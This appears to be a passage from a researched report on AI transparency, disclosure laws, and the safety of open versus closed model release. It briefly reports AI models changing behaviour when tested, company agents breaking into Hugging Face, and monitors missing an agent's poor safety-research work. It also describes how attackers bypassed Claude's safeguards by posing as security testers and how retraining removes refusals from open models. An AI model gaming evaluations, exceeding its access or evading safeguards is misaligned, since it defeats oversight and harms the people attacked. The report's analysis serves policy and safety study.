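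Anthropic also publishes reports on how people misuse Claude. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes cases from Anthropic's September report, including a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali and guidance software for weapons in Yemen. These reports can help governments and other developers recognise similar threats. They also advertise Anthropic's ability to catch offenders, so publishing them is only partly against its interest. The developer of an open model would have trouble writing such a report about copies of the model it doesn't run.

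Candour can bring other benefits, such as attracting safety researchers or persuading governments that the whole industry needs rules. Outsiders see only the findings that companies choose to release, so a few frank reports don't show how often a company withholds bad news. Wired reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish economic research on AI's harms, and that this had contributed to staff departures. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research.

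Some problems would remain even if companies published everything they knew. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives the example of COMPAS, a statistical tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but a statistician could check it if the company revealed it. A frontier model, however, may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which Bengio and colleagues report has become more common. Its developer can then honestly publish test results that are wrong.

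### What the law requires

Most AI risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, but a few governments had begun to require common practices by law. The table summarises four sets of rules that affect frontier developers.

| Rules | What companies must publish | What they must give officials | What open developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents, usually within 15 days | The same as closed developers |
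| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027 | Largely the same as in California | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The same as closed developers |
| The EU's AI Act, with fines for model developers since August 2026 | A summary of the training data | Technical documents on request; risk assessments and serious incidents for the most powerful models | A data summary and a copyright policy; the full set of duties for the most powerful models |
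| US securities law | Finances and risks that matter to investors | Public filings, and answers to regulators' questions | Whatever their listing requires, regardless of how they release models |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, but its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Meta and Alibaba are well above that. A company that gives away its models and has no other large business may fall below it, so the main duties could fail to cover a capable open developer such as DeepSeek. California would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no operations in the United States.

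Large companies must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and they may not make misleading statements about it. They can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but generally have to explain the omission. They send their reports on internal use of models to a state agency, not to the public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that RAISE and the EU's code of practice also address the risks of internal use.

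California defines a critical incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Neither the break-ins of 2026 nor Astra's poor work on safety research would clearly qualify. Even if they did, the company would have to inform officials but would not have to publish a report.

The EU requires every developer that offers a general-purpose model there, whether open or closed, to publish a summary of its training data, including the main websites it collected text from. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Wan and colleagues expect the rule to improve scores on data, the topic about which companies are most secretive.

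Open developers are exempt from some of the EU's documentation rules if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model freely. Meta's Llama 4 licence, which places a condition on very large companies, does not meet that standard. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk" under the law. The EU presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

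Securities law has no rules specific to AI models, but it can force companies to disclose facts they would otherwise keep secret. In 2025 Anthropic earned none of the index's nine points for computing power. A year later, its prospectus disclosed how much it spent on computing for research and how much on computing for serving customers. OpenAI, which is not yet listed, has no duty to publish comparable accounts, though the law forbids it to mislead its investors.

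Under securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. An externality can fail that test because the company may never have to pay for it.

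## Is open or closed release safer?

If a model could help someone cause a disaster, closed release is safer against misuse, because the developer can monitor its use, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw it. But the public then depends on one company to do this well and report the results honestly. If a model adds little to what criminals can already do, the benefits of open release often outweigh the small extra risk. People disagree mainly about models between these two cases, and open models' hacking abilities are moving into that range.

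### Who controls a model after its release?

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can monitor its use? | The developer and the partners that run it | Whoever runs each copy |
| Who can correct or withdraw it? | The developer, for all users at once | Nobody can recall the copies, and each user decides whether to install a correction |
| Who can remove its safeguards? | The developer, though users sometimes find ways around them | Anyone able to retrain the model, who can then share the altered version |
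| Who can inspect it? | Outsiders can test its answers, but need permission to see more | Anyone can study the weights, though not necessarily the training data |
| Who has power over it? | The developer sets the rules, the price and who may use it | The developer chooses its original behaviour, and users can change it |

OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of ChatGPT, but it could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, because people had downloaded their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month.

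The permanence of open models also protects honest users. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which prevents scientists from repeating experiments on them. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company.

Open weights also help safety research. Some of it, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer, requires the weights, and DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. But Casper and colleagues write that some major open developers use legal terms or technical obstacles to hinder good-faith tests of their safeguards.

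### How well do closed developers catch misuse?

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had caught a hacking group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. It concluded that the group worked for the Chinese state, banned its accounts and warned the victims. The developer of an open model would have had no accounts to ban and might never have learned of the attack. But the hackers had already targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few. They had got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing.

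That disguise works because the same request can be harmless or criminal. A company looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same help from a model as a thief does, so a developer that blocks every such request also turns away defenders. Closed models don't always refuse these requests, even when they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public version of o3, a closed model, refused only 0.7% of the time in OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI had judged o3 well below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability, so it had little reason to make the model stricter.

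Some developers of closed models also let customers retrain a model through their own service. This can weaken the model's safeguards much as retraining an open model does, but the developer can at least see who is doing it.

Keeping the weights private does not prevent harm that starts inside the company. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research. Someone could also steal the weights and use them as freely as an open model's, while honest researchers would still have no access.

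Nobody knows what share of misuse the developers of closed models catch. They publish cases they caught, but neither they nor outsiders can count the cases that went unnoticed.

### How durable are an open model's safeguards?

Some safeguards are separate programs that check a user's request or the model's answer. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can switch these off. Other safeguards come from training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo them.

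Researchers have tried to make models' refusals survive retraining, with limited success. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues write that even the best fail after several hundred steps of retraining when other researchers attack them. People can already download thousands of altered language models with weakened safeguards.

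Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Most criminals therefore don't need the skill to alter a model themselves. The largest models still need expensive computers to retrain or run, which keeps many people from misusing them. Safeguards can also weaken by accident when someone retrains a model on harmless material for an ordinary purpose.

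Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising, because retraining can't easily add knowledge the model never had. In one study that Casper and colleagues describe, this filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The model could still answer dangerous questions when someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. OpenAI tried a milder version with gpt-oss, roughly halving some of the biology data, and found no clear effect on the model's biology scores.

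### The marginal-risk test

Removing a model's safeguards does little harm if criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond that of existing technology. They applied their six-step test to sexual images that people make by altering photographs without the subject's consent. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

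1. **Identify the threat.** The people who make these images usually act alone or in online groups, and their victims include both people they know and public figures.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** People had long made such images with photo-editing software. An automated service on the messaging app Telegram, which used older AI methods, had produced more than 100,000 of them.
3. **Examine the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a nonprofit helps them coordinate. Nobody can remove the software from people's own computers.
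4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users had adapted open image models to depict particular people, so someone with no editing skill could now make the images. Closed developers can block such requests, while users of open models can easily get around the restrictions. Several real incidents had already harmed people.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** It is too late to withdraw the models, but websites can remove versions that someone has adapted for this abuse. Lawmakers can punish those who make or share the images, though anonymous and encrypted channels make enforcement hard.
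6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** People will go on misusing the existing models even if future ones have better safeguards, and some of the images will spread on channels that nobody moderates.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case. They reached the opposite conclusion about using AI to find software flaws, because attackers already had good tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that improvements in AI would not shift the balance dramatically towards attackers. The evidence from 2026 puts both assumptions in doubt.

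Six of the seven earlier studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined had left at least one step of the test incomplete. Those studies were therefore not enough on their own to establish that open models made misuse worse, though this did not mean the risks were small.

The test isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A series of releases can also be dangerous together even if each one passes the test. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to criminals than the best available one. Each increase is small, but after ten releases the newest model is 63% more useful to them than the best model available before the series began.

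### What OpenAI found before releasing gpt-oss

In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI applied similar reasoning to gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing power. They retrained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to almost zero, and the model remained about as capable as before on general tests.

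On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on practical knowledge but worse on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It did worse than human experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures.

Retraining gpt-oss made little difference to its hacking ability. No version of it beat o3, and none of the models could complete any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without help. gpt-oss failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches too soon.

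OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model was below its "High" thresholds for biology and hacking, and that the release would add little to what other open models could do. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it let outside experts review the method. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the experts considered most urgent. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models, so it probably underestimated what they could do, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

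The timing of the tests shows a weakness in judging models by marginal risk. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1. During the tests, Alibaba and Moonshot released stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. The added risk of releasing gpt-oss therefore fell, though the model itself was no safer. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers must also consider a model's absolute risk.

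### What governments found in Chinese open models

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model solved 40% of the challenges in one hacking test, compared with 50% for the American open model gpt-oss and 74% for OpenAI's closed GPT-5. In a second test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 51%, gpt-oss 42% and GPT-5 66%. So the best Chinese open model was not a big improvement on an American one that anyone could already download.

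Open models improved quickly over the next eight months. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The two models' hacking abilities were similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Their safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. An attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

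In July 2026 the two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, tested a stronger model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, before its weights were public (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Most capable US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
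| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |
| Flaws in browser software that the model used to run its own code, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Moonshot released the weights soon afterwards, as TechInformed reports.

Kimi K3 may add risk even though the table shows that much better hacking models already exist. The testers switched off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on, so an attacker they block may get more help from Kimi K3. The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended company would be, because it had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore suggest a danger to small organisations with weak security rather than to every company.

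UK AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Z.ai took five months to match Mythos Preview at building attack tools. That may be too little time, because many organisations take longer to update their systems.

The open models were further behind in the long simulated attacks than in short tests of particular skills. In *Import AI 465* (2026), Jack Clark links this to the idea that open models are sometimes less adaptable than they first appear. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models and so benefits from such doubts.

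### Who pays to make open models safe?

Casper and colleagues examined the published reports on ten of the most-downloaded open language model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. They looked for five safety measures that still matter once the weights are public.

| Safety measure | Number of the ten that reported it |
|---|---|
| Removing harmful material from the training data or otherwise choosing data for safety | 6 |
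| Testing what the model can do after someone alters it | 1 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist alteration | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 |
| Making copies and altered versions traceable | 0 |

This count leaves out any measures developers took but did not report, as well as the separate safety filters some of them published. All five American companies on the list mentioned choosing data for safety, as did Alibaba, but DeepSeek and Z.ai did not.

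Open developers have little financial reason to do more. Most of their users pay them nothing, and a criminal can remove an expensive safeguard. It is also unclear who is responsible when someone alters a model and uses it to cause harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that companies have limited incentives to develop durable safeguards. But large companies such as Google and Microsoft have reputations and other businesses to protect, which may be why they reported more than some smaller developers.

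A closed developer gets more in return for its spending on safety than an open one does. Customers and courts can trace a harmful answer back to it, and the systems that detect dangerous use can also detect fraud and copying. But a closed developer still has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. An open developer has the same problem and can more easily blame whoever altered the model.

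Competition between open developers makes restraint less effective. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it is worse for open weights because the least cautious developer's release is permanent.

Websites that host open models could help prevent abuse. Hugging Face, for instance, can remove versions altered for abuse. But it hosts far too many models to test them all thoroughly, and people can share files elsewhere.

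### Does openness prevent a concentration of power?

The strongest argument for open weights as a safety measure is that a few companies might otherwise control a technology that everyone depends on. Kapoor and colleagues write that a closed developer alone decides what its model may say or do, even when people use it to find information or communicate with each other. If many products rely on the same model, they may all fail in the same way. Users of an open model can change its behaviour and don't need the developer's permission to keep using it.

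People can modify an open model to remove its censorship, just as criminals can modify it to remove its safeguards. CAISI found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% when asked in English. If a closed model had such a bias, its users would have to accept it or change supplier. After the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, the American company Perplexity retrained it to answer questions that the original avoided, and released the new version.

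However, open release spreads power less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. Running the largest models takes expensive chips, and a few companies control the supply. Users of an open model also depend on its developer for the next version, which may be closed, as Meta's was in April 2026.

Open release can also give power to people who will abuse it. Tse and colleagues leave the risk of losing control of AI out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. This is a serious gap, because a developer could shut down a closed model on its own servers if it began to act against people's wishes, but nobody could shut down every copy of an open one. Evidence is lacking so far partly because such an event would be new.

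An open model that is several months behind the best closed models still limits the power of closed developers, because it gives customers an alternative and lets researchers check how such systems work. Delaying the release of dangerous weights would therefore preserve much of this benefit, unless the newest closed models gave their owners an advantage that others could not later overcome.

### When should a developer publish the weights?

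Some people think developers should publish weights unless there is good evidence against doing so. Mark Zuckerberg comes closest to this position among the heads of large AI companies, although Meta still tests its models against its safety framework. The position would be much harder to defend if investigators traced a major attack to an altered open model and found that closed models would have refused to help. Studies showing that open models help attackers more than defenders would also count against it. Özcan and colleagues reply that waiting for such proof could be harmful, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

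OpenAI and Anthropic favour keeping models closed if they are too dangerous. OpenAI published gpt-oss only after finding that the model fell below the company's thresholds, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public altogether. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but there is no agreed point at which a developer must withhold them, according to Zhang.

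That point is hard to set because tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe," as the machine-learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons. In February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it might soon be unable to rule out that a new model had crossed the company's next threshold. The case for a threshold would be weaker if criminals could get the same help from closed models even though those models are monitored, or if researchers developed safeguards that survived retraining.

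A third position is to release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, propose sorting models into three groups:

- **Green:** The risk is acceptable even after someone has altered the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with precautions, so the developer starts with approved researchers, or offers the model through its own service.
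- **Red:** The risk is unacceptable, so the developer suspends the release.

They argue that the thresholds should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can't rely on monitoring an open model's use or withdrawing it after release. Developers should judge a model by the most dangerous version a well-funded attacker could make from it, and regularly check whether small increases have added up to a large one. The acceptable risk also depends on how well society can defend itself, for example by screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences.

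This is a stricter standard than most open developers have followed, and it comes partly from a company that would have to obey it. But Tse and colleagues leave the final decision to "holistic judgment", so two developers could put the same model in different groups. Under the framework, no outside body can overrule them.

Z.ai used a version of staged release for GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Selected security organisations tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.ai's service, and the company published the weights last. The early stages can reveal misuse that laboratory tests miss, while Z.ai can still withhold the weights. The best evidence for staged release would be a case where a developer found a danger at an early stage and kept the weights private. If the early stages never changed a decision, or if rivals published equally capable models in the meantime, staging would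 only delay the harm.

An article in Just Security argues that open and closed models should have to pass the same tests, and that any model that passes should count as safe. A common standard would make it harder for developers to choose lenient tests for themselves. But a pass can be weaker evidence of safety for an open model, because users can alter the model afterwards. A fair comparison would test the open model after a determined attempt to retrain it for harmful use, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and would have skilled testers try to get around the closed model's safeguards.
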